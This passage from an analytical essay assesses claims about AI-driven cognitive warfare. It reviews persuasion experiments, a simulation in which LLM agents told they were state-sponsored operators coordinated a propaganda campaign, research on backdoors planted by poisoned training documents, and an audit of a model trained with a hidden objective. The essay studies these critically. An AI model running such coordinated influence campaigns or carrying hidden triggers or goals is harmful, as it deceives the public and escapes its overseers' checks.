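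Most of the effect fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months later. An attacker would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep them talking for months, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

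### What eight covert weeks achieved

All these participants had agreed to take part, and most had a conversation meant only to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

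Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) offer a way to think about the gap in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which separates receiving a message from accepting it. Laboratory studies guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to sit through the conversation. A covert chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up, and even then the user may want help with an essay or a tax form and ignore the aside. The 1-point result includes the losses at both steps, which a real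 attacker would also face.

In an electorate of ten million, one percentage point would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close vote. But to get that effect, an attacker would need all ten million to use a chatbot it controlled for two months, with no rival pushing the other way. Very few organisations could do that, and the obvious candidates are the companies that run popular chatbots, not a foreign intelligence service with a network of fake accounts.

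However, Velez and colleagues hid that their chatbot was trying to persuade, whereas an influence operation mainly has to hide who is behind it. A fake account can pose as a neighbour and argue openly about a policy, which is much closer to the conversation that produced 21 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to weaken them, so learning that an account is run by AI may not protect the target. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is therefore evidence against the idea that slow, hidden influence through a daily assistant works, but much weaker evidence against the persuasiveness of fake people who argue in public.

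Fake personas, like chatbots, need people to engage with them. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, stresses in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots persuade only those who do, which is a high bar. Fourteen minutes of a stranger's attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects found in studies have not shown up in the world, although campaigns everywhere can buy the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way conversations, but evidence that this works as it does in the laboratory is missing.

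### The 500 agents

A swarm might avoid the problem of attention, because people can absorb an apparent consensus from their feeds without talking to anyone. Rickli and Knappe write that this risk "is not hypothetical" and cite the USC study, in which, they say, 500 AI agents independently coordinated to promote a political candidate. They also cite an estimate that companies used 28.6 million agents in 2025, but that figure is about business software and has little bearing on propaganda.

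Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network modelled on X. Their main results come from ten runs with 50 agents each, including ten campaign operators. To check whether size mattered, they also ran a 500-agent version with 100 operators and 400 agents playing ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. No human took part in either version, so the study could not show that anyone was persuaded.

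The researchers told each operator that it was a state-sponsored agent whose job was to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. They compared three conditions. In the first, operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew their teammates' names. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, and a separate agent ranked the most popular proposals and sent them back as a shared plan.

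In the 50-agent runs, 96 per cent of operators' re-shares went to fellow operators when they knew who their teammates were, up from 83 per cent when they did not. Adding the shared plan did not change that figure. Knowing their teammates also made the operators' posts more alike and raised the campaign's re-shares by simulated users from 0.75 to 1.02 per post, or to 1.19 with the shared plan. The larger run showed the same pattern, with weaker ties between operators.

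In the second and third conditions, the prompts that Orlando and colleagues print in an appendix not only named the operators' teammates but also instructed the operators to coordinate actively with them, adding that "Coordination is not optional". *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's announcement, presents as the most striking finding that merely telling the bots who their teammates were produced this coordination. The finding is less striking because agents that coordinated in those two conditions were following instructions. Only the first condition lacked the order, and there a common goal and a common hashtag would make the operators share each other's posts anyway.

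The agents did work out tactics for themselves, and this part of the result supports Rickli and Knappe's argument. Nobody scripted which posts to boost or what to write. The agents copied messages that had already done well, and in their planning sessions they proposed keeping a unified message and seeking out receptive users, much as human-run campaigns do. A single human operator could plausibly hand this work to software, so the difficulty of coordination would limit subversion less than it used to. Smaller models often failed to write convincing campaign posts, so the model has to be good enough, but it doesn't have to be new. The Llama model in the main runs was already old by 2026.

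The simulation is much weaker as evidence about impact. Operators made up a fifth of the population, far more than in a real network, and no moderator suspended them. The main sign of success was that simulated users adopted the hashtag, but they could do so while disagreeing with it. Sympathetic users adopted it quickly, while opponents needed many more exposures. Orlando and colleagues warn against reading the results as estimates of real-world impact.

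*IO Factory* (2026), a later simulator of AI-run influence campaigns, tracks what each simulated user sees and compares each campaign with an active baseline, but its audience still consists of language models. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which most models cheaply produced election falsehoods that seemed more human than text written by people. Convincing posts and automatic coordination are therefore both feasible, but a simulated audience still cannot show whether a manufactured majority changes real people's minds, or for how long.

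### AI systems as targets

Rickli and Knappe's third claim concerns data poisoning, which means changing how an AI model behaves by planting material in the data it learns from. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the open web, where anyone can publish. Rickli and Knappe report that 250 poisoned documents are enough to embed a hidden vulnerability in a language model, and conclude that such attacks "need little to succeed".

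In that 2025 experiment, which Anthropic ran with British research institutes, the poisoned model produced gibberish when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase and otherwise worked normally. This is a serious security problem, because the model's owner could miss the flaw in ordinary testing. But it is quite different from making a model repeat propaganda. An unusual trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents, whereas a vast number of honest accounts would contradict a false account of who started a war. The model would also have to repeat the falsehood in answer to ordinary questions that don't contain a trigger. The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many documents it would take to plant a political falsehood.

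Some governments may be trying to poison AI models. *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI*, published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), states that Russia deliberately adds disinformation to the material used to train them. Rickli and Knappe call this practice "LLM grooming". They add that a model may also repeat disinformation without deliberate poisoning when little credible information exists on a subject, a gap they call a data void.

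Either explanation could account for a chatbot repeating a Russian story, so counting such answers cannot show which is right. A better test would compare answers across subjects. If seeding overwhelms reliable sources, chatbots should repeat false stories even about events that major news organisations have covered in detail. If data voids are to blame, the errors should cluster around obscure places and very specific rumours that only the propaganda site has covered. Researchers would also have to separate what a model learned in training from what it finds by searching the web during a conversation, because a propaganda page can reach a chatbot's answer through search within hours without ever entering any training data.

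The two explanations can also apply together. Rickli and Knappe suggest that swarms could fill a data void quickly, before reliable accounts appear. This is more plausible than swarms distorting model output on all subjects, because in a data void the attacker's claims have no competition. Targeting only data voids also limits the damage, since few people tend to ask about subjects with little written about them. Breaking news is the exception, because many people look for answers before anyone has checked the facts.

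Model collapse can occur without an attacker, when developers train new models on text that earlier models generated. Each model reproduces common patterns better than rare ones and adds some errors, so if its output becomes the next model's training data, unusual facts and styles gradually disappear and errors accumulate. The danger is greatest when synthetic text replaces human text instead of adding to it. Rickli and Knappe are right to list model collapse as a threat to the quality of information, but it does not push a model towards any particular government's view, and an adversary could not easily steer it.

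Rickli and Knappe warn that compromising a model may also contaminate human cognition, which makes data poisoning part of cognitive warfare as well as sabotage. Velez and colleagues came close to testing this effect on people. Their chatbot argued for a chosen position without telling users it was doing so, as a successfully compromised assistant might, and the researchers controlled it far more completely than someone planting documents on the web could. It moved opinion by about a point. But the participants already had a view on the policy. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar event has no view to defend and may accept the first answer, so a false fact planted in a data void could have more effect than a hidden argument about taxes.

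## The countermeasures Rickli proposes and the objections to them

Rickli's earliest remedies were international. In his 2023 article on deepfakes, he backed a UN agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recently endorsed such an agency. Rickli wanted it to collect knowledge and have regulatory powers. He thought it could succeed only if scientists, companies and civil society took part alongside governments, and he suggested Geneva as the venue.

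IAEA inspectors can compare what they find with a state's records because uranium and plutonium are scarce and measurable. But anyone who has an AI model's file can copy it, and the same model can write propaganda and tax letters. Inspectors could watch the few data centres large enough to train the most advanced models, but an influence operation doesn't need those models, as the USC simulation showed with agents that ran on an older one.

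The UN has since built something like the knowledge half of Rickli's proposed agency. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's first report came out in July 2026 and covers information and democracy among its seven subjects, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Days later, the first Dialogue in Geneva drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, as well as from companies and civil society groups. But EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the participants' statements said very little about a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace or security.

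Neither body can inspect or regulate anything. The Dialogue's co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagree about what institutions they want, in a summary quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. In November 2026 Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A day later he told the Security Council that AI-driven falsehoods had already fuelled polarisation and that parties must agree on what is real before they can agree on peace (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

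### Subversion control

In *Peace of Mind*, Rickli and colleagues also proposed "subversion control", a set of international rules on subversion modelled on arms control. It would include red lines, bans, norms of responsible state behaviour and non-binding agreements, and would cover subversion and the technologies that make it easier. They also want researchers to work out what counts as an "attack", a "weapon" or an "injury" when the target is the mind, but do not offer their own definitions.

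Arms control usually starts with counting weapons, such as missiles or warheads. Subversion relies on accounts, data and software that millions of people use for other purposes, so limiting their number would make little sense. Rules about conduct are a better fit. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly endorsed them that December. The same month, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine, an attack that Western governments later blamed on Russian military intelligence.

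Enforcing any such rule also requires establishing who broke it. The deniability that attracts states to cognitive warfare would make a ban on it unusually hard to verify. Social media companies can sometimes trace a network of fake accounts from login records and payments. But a government accused on that evidence can deny the accusation, as Russia did over Romania, and a treaty body would have to decide whether to trust a private company's findings.

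Subversion is also difficult to separate from lawful persuasion, since states openly run foreign broadcasters and lobby each other's politicians. The definition Rickli and colleagues borrow from Maschmeyer helps because it makes secrecy essential to subversion. A rule could forbid states to hide their sponsorship of political messages abroad. It would cover the Internet Research Agency's accounts posing as Americans without requiring anyone to decide whether a message was true.

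A wider rule would be risky. In 2011, Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a UN code of conduct under which governments would curb information that undermines other countries' political and social stability. An authoritarian government could apply that description to foreign journalism or an exiled opponent's video channel. Rickli and colleagues want to protect democracies, but they don't explain how negotiators would keep subversion control from becoming such an agreement.

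They also concede that the lack of rules has not been catastrophic so far, because disinformation and cyberattacks have had a mixed record of achieving strategic goals. The urgency of their proposal therefore depends on their forecast that these operations will become much more effective. To improve such forecasts, they want governments to monitor new technologies and look for "weak signals", early hints of a large change. They think this takes "polymath skills", an understanding of both a technology and the society around it. The advice is sensible, but their only example of its impact is Rickli's own Polymath Initiative.

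### Do the laws of war already cover the mind?

Rickli and colleagues argue that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, does not fit cognitive warfare. Its basic terms depend on physical force, territory and visible effects such as wounds or destruction. A campaign that changes people's beliefs may involve none of these, so they warn of a "legal, normative, and ethical vacuum".

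Pierrick Devidal, a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, rejected the idea of a legal vacuum in a blog post in February 2026. He was discussing cognitive warfare in general, not Rickli's brief. He argued that it is not a new domain of war and that existing law already regulates its methods. Armies may deceive an enemy as long as they obey the rest of humanitarian law. Human rights law, including the rights to privacy and freedom of thought, applies both during and outside armed conflict.

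Devidal finds the prospect of a battlefield in the brain "profoundly alarming". Military planners who adopt the idea explicitly include civilians among the potential targets, and their talk of blurred lines between war and peace weakens legal protections he considers clear. He fears a "cognitive arms race" in which each side justifies its research by pointing to the other's. He also doubts that manipulation would replace force and so spare lives, because advocates of cyber operations and drones made similar promises and cities are still being destroyed.

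Rickli and colleagues also want to prevent the militarisation of the mind, and Devidal is open to new laws protecting the brain, so they disagree more about language than about aims. Rickli and colleagues call the mind a domain of warfare to argue for regulation, but armed forces can use the same phrase to ask for funding.

Devidal's legal argument is strongest for wartime. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it doesn't cover interference in elections like those in Romania and Moldova. Human rights law still applies in peacetime, but governments dispute how far it binds a state in its treatment of people abroad. The legal scholar Henning Lahmann, a critic of the concept of cognitive warfare, accepts in Verfassungsblog's *European Security and the Threat of ‘Cognitive Warfare’* (2024) that foreign information manipulation violates international law only in exceptional cases.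 The gap Rickli and colleagues identify is therefore real, but it lies mostly outside humanitarian law.

Widening the meaning of "attack" to fill the gap would create a danger that they do not discuss. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence after an armed attack. "Armed attack" is a separate legal term from "attack" in humanitarian law, but a government looking for a pretext could treat them as the same and respond to fake posts with missile strikes.

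### Deterrence and resilience

Since international rules may take years, Rickli and colleagues also urged states to build societal resilience, a population's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Rickli and Knappe focused on this in their October 2025 article for the GCSP, where they distinguish two ways to deter an attacker. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a painful response, such as retaliation, public exposure, or spreading competing narratives among the adversary's population. Deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed.

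They emphasise deterrence by denial because cognitive warfare works through civilians, so a population that resists manipulation removes the attacker's reason to try. It is also hard to punish an attacker who can deny involvement or shut out competing narratives.

But denial deters only attackers who expect to fail, and the effects of these operations are hard to measure. If AI also makes an attempt almost free, an attacker has little reason to hold back even against a resilient public. Resilience may thus deter nobody, but it would still be worth having if it limited the damage.

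Rickli and Knappe's more specific goal is cognitive security, a condition in which hostile manipulation does not change how people think, though no society will fully reach it. They recommend four kinds of measure.

- **Public awareness.** The Swedish government's handbook *Don't Be Fooled* teaches people of all ages to protect themselves against disinformation, for instance by comparing several sources.
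- **Education.** Finland teaches children about disinformation from primary school onwards. Rickli and Knappe say this has improved people's ability to find and assess information online, but they do not separate the effect of these lessons from that of Finland's generally strong schools.
- **Technology.** Taiwan has used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote on one another's short statements and the software picks out those that appeal to opposing groups. Rickli and Knappe call it Taiwanese, although Americans developed it, and credit Taiwan's approach with helping to counter Chinese disinformation in the 2024 election. They give no estimate of how much it helped, and a consultation tool does nothing to remove fake accounts.
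- **Regulation.** Neurorights would protect a person's brain and mental life, including data from brain sensors. In 2021 Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution. Such laws could prevent the abuses Rickli expects from neurotechnology, but they wouldn't have affected the election campaigns he cites, none of which used brain data.

### Three minutes of training

On education, Rickli and Knappe cite a study in which training showed signs of working after only three minutes. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) randomly assigned 151 American adults to one of two short lessons. One group learned to pause before acting on a message, check important information through a separate source, and consider matters such as privacy and consent. The control group learned about passwords, software updates and backups. Both groups then took the same 18-question test. The first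 group got 65.3 per cent of the answers right, and the control group got 57.4 per cent.

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but much of the test concerned workplace security. In one question, a chief executive appeared to request gift cards by email, and 80 per cent of the trained group chose to check with the executive first, compared with 65 per cent of the controls. In the part most like disinformation, people judged short claims, such as a report that NASA had found liquid water on Pluto. The trained group scored 62.0 per cent on this part and the controls 57.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

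Participants improved most on ethical questions, for which Aydin counted answers as correct if they respected values such as consent. They had just learned to consider consent in the lesson, so they may have improved partly because they remembered it. Aydin also tested people immediately and asked what they would do, without observing what they did. The study supports Rickli and Knappe's cautious wording about "signs" of effectiveness, but it provides little evidence about resistance to a foreign campaign months later.

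The evidence on how long training lasts is better. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on "inoculation", which warns people about manipulation and shows them a weakened example. A text about climate misinformation had a fairly large effect at first (0.74 standard deviations), which fell to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29, when the evidence for any remaining effect was weak. Short videos could also work for a month. A game in which players spread fake news had a large immediate effect that was no longer statistically significant after nine days.

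How much people remembered was the best predictor of how long the protection lasted, and reminders helped. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a review of pandemic studies, likewise found that the effects faded without repetition. Finland's years of schooling are therefore a more promising model than a three-minute lesson, although these experiments did not test school programmes.

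Training can also make people doubt true claims. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to avoid this by teaching common persuasion tricks together with a reminder that a claim may use them and still be true. Among 749 American adults, the lesson did not significantly improve average ability to tell true claims from false ones, but it did help with claims on unfamiliar topics. Belief in true claims stayed the same. The benefit is modest, but people most need help with unfamiliar claims, because fact-checkers may not have reached them yet.

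### Protecting organisations and AI models

In 2026 Rickli and Knappe extended cognitive security to organisations and AI systems. They want organisations to verify information before it influences a decision, audit their AI, and use red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They recommend countering data poisoning with in-house or national models trained on trusted datasets. They also hope for progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, so that auditors can trace why a model behaves as it does. They propose monitoring false stories across platforms and using defensive AI agents to spot coordination that doesn't look human.

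Aydin's gift-card question offers slight evidence for verification habits, but it didn't test them in practice. Auditing has been tested more rigorously. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, with interpretability among their methods. The fourth, which could only use the model as an outside customer would, failed. Most organisations are outside customers, so they would depend on the developer to look inside the model.

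Guo and colleagues also tested how well AI judges claims. GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, rated the believability of true and AI-written false claims about events after its training on a seven-point scale. The average gap between true and false claims grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points when the model received both the lesson on persuasion tricks and the reminder. The lesson without the reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at the task because it rated true claims as less believable. A defensive agent could make the same mistake across a whole platform.

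Detecting a swarm is a different task from judging one claim. In the USC simulation, the campaign's agents mostly re-shared each other's posts. Software could look for that pattern, but an attacker could tell the agents to vary it. Rickli and Knappe say cross-platform monitoring "shows promise" but give no error rate, and even a small share of false alarms would affect many real people. Trusted datasets also raise the problem of who decides what to trust, particularly when a government pays for the model.

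### What AI labels can do

The European Union has gone further than the UN by making some transparency rules binding. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark AI-generated content (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). Those who use the systems must label certain deepfakes and AI-written texts on matters of public interest. People must also be told when a system is being used to recognise their emotions, a use of data that Rickli has warned about. Companies had until 2 December to adapt AI systems already on the market, a grace period that has just ended (*EU AI Content Labelling Rules Take Effect*, 2026).

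A foreign intelligence service will not label its own fakes, although marks added automatically by a commercial generator may remain if the service doesn't remove them. An AI label also shows how a message was made, not whether it is true. The research review *Belief in False Information* (2026) found that warnings about false information reduce belief in it. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that AI labels have not been shown to make messages less persuasive. Kovalchuk concludes that the rules can improve transparency but cannot alone deal with foreign interference and political division.

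### Security against free speech

Lahmann's main objection is that governments have come to treat public debate as a security problem, and so look to armies and intelligence services for solutions. He discusses a proposed NATO warning system that would use AI to detect hostile campaigns across social networks and news sites, and might eventually send alerts to citizens' phones. It would have to monitor ordinary people's communications. Platforms already search for fake accounts, but under a contract with their users and only on their own services. In his earlier essay for Ethik und Militär, Lahmann calls state monitoring across all platforms categorically different.

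Such a system would also struggle to separate foreign agents from citizens with a right to speak. In 2023 many people in Paris feared a plague of bedbugs, and reports later blamed Russia. Lahmann thinks Russian operatives probably just exploited a rumour that was already spreading, and asks at what point the rumour became cognitive warfare. An algorithm that suppressed the story would also have silenced Parisians who were worried about bedbugs.

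Official warnings may reduce trust as well. Lahmann imagines someone who dislikes the government receiving an alert that a story about vaccine dangers is false and part of a Russian campaign. That person may well take the alert as proof that the government has something to hide. General warnings about deepfakes carry a similar risk, given the doubts about real footage that Twomey and colleagues found.

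Lahmann adds that restricting rights requires good evidence of harm, and in 2024 he saw very little evidence that hostile campaigns affect people's behaviour at all. Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment has since weakened that point, but an experiment on willing participants cannot justify monitoring a whole population to stop campaigns whose effects nobody has measured.

Rickli and Knappe argue that open societies must protect their information space "without compromising the principles on which they rest". They say the main instruments are mostly non-military and include education, quality journalism and tools for verifying information. These require no surveillance and would be useful even if foreign campaigns turned out to have little effect. This position is harder to reconcile with the Swiss parliament's decision to add the cognitive domain to the army's task, or with Rickli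 and Knappe's own 2026 call to treat the foundations of human cognition as "critical infrastructure".

Rickli and Knappe propose cross-platform monitoring and defensive agents, but they do not say who would run these systems, what private data they could collect, or how a person wrongly flagged as part of a foreign campaign could appeal. Independent researchers could search public posts for coordinated accounts without judging what the posts say, but a security agency with access to private messages would pose the danger Lahmann describes.
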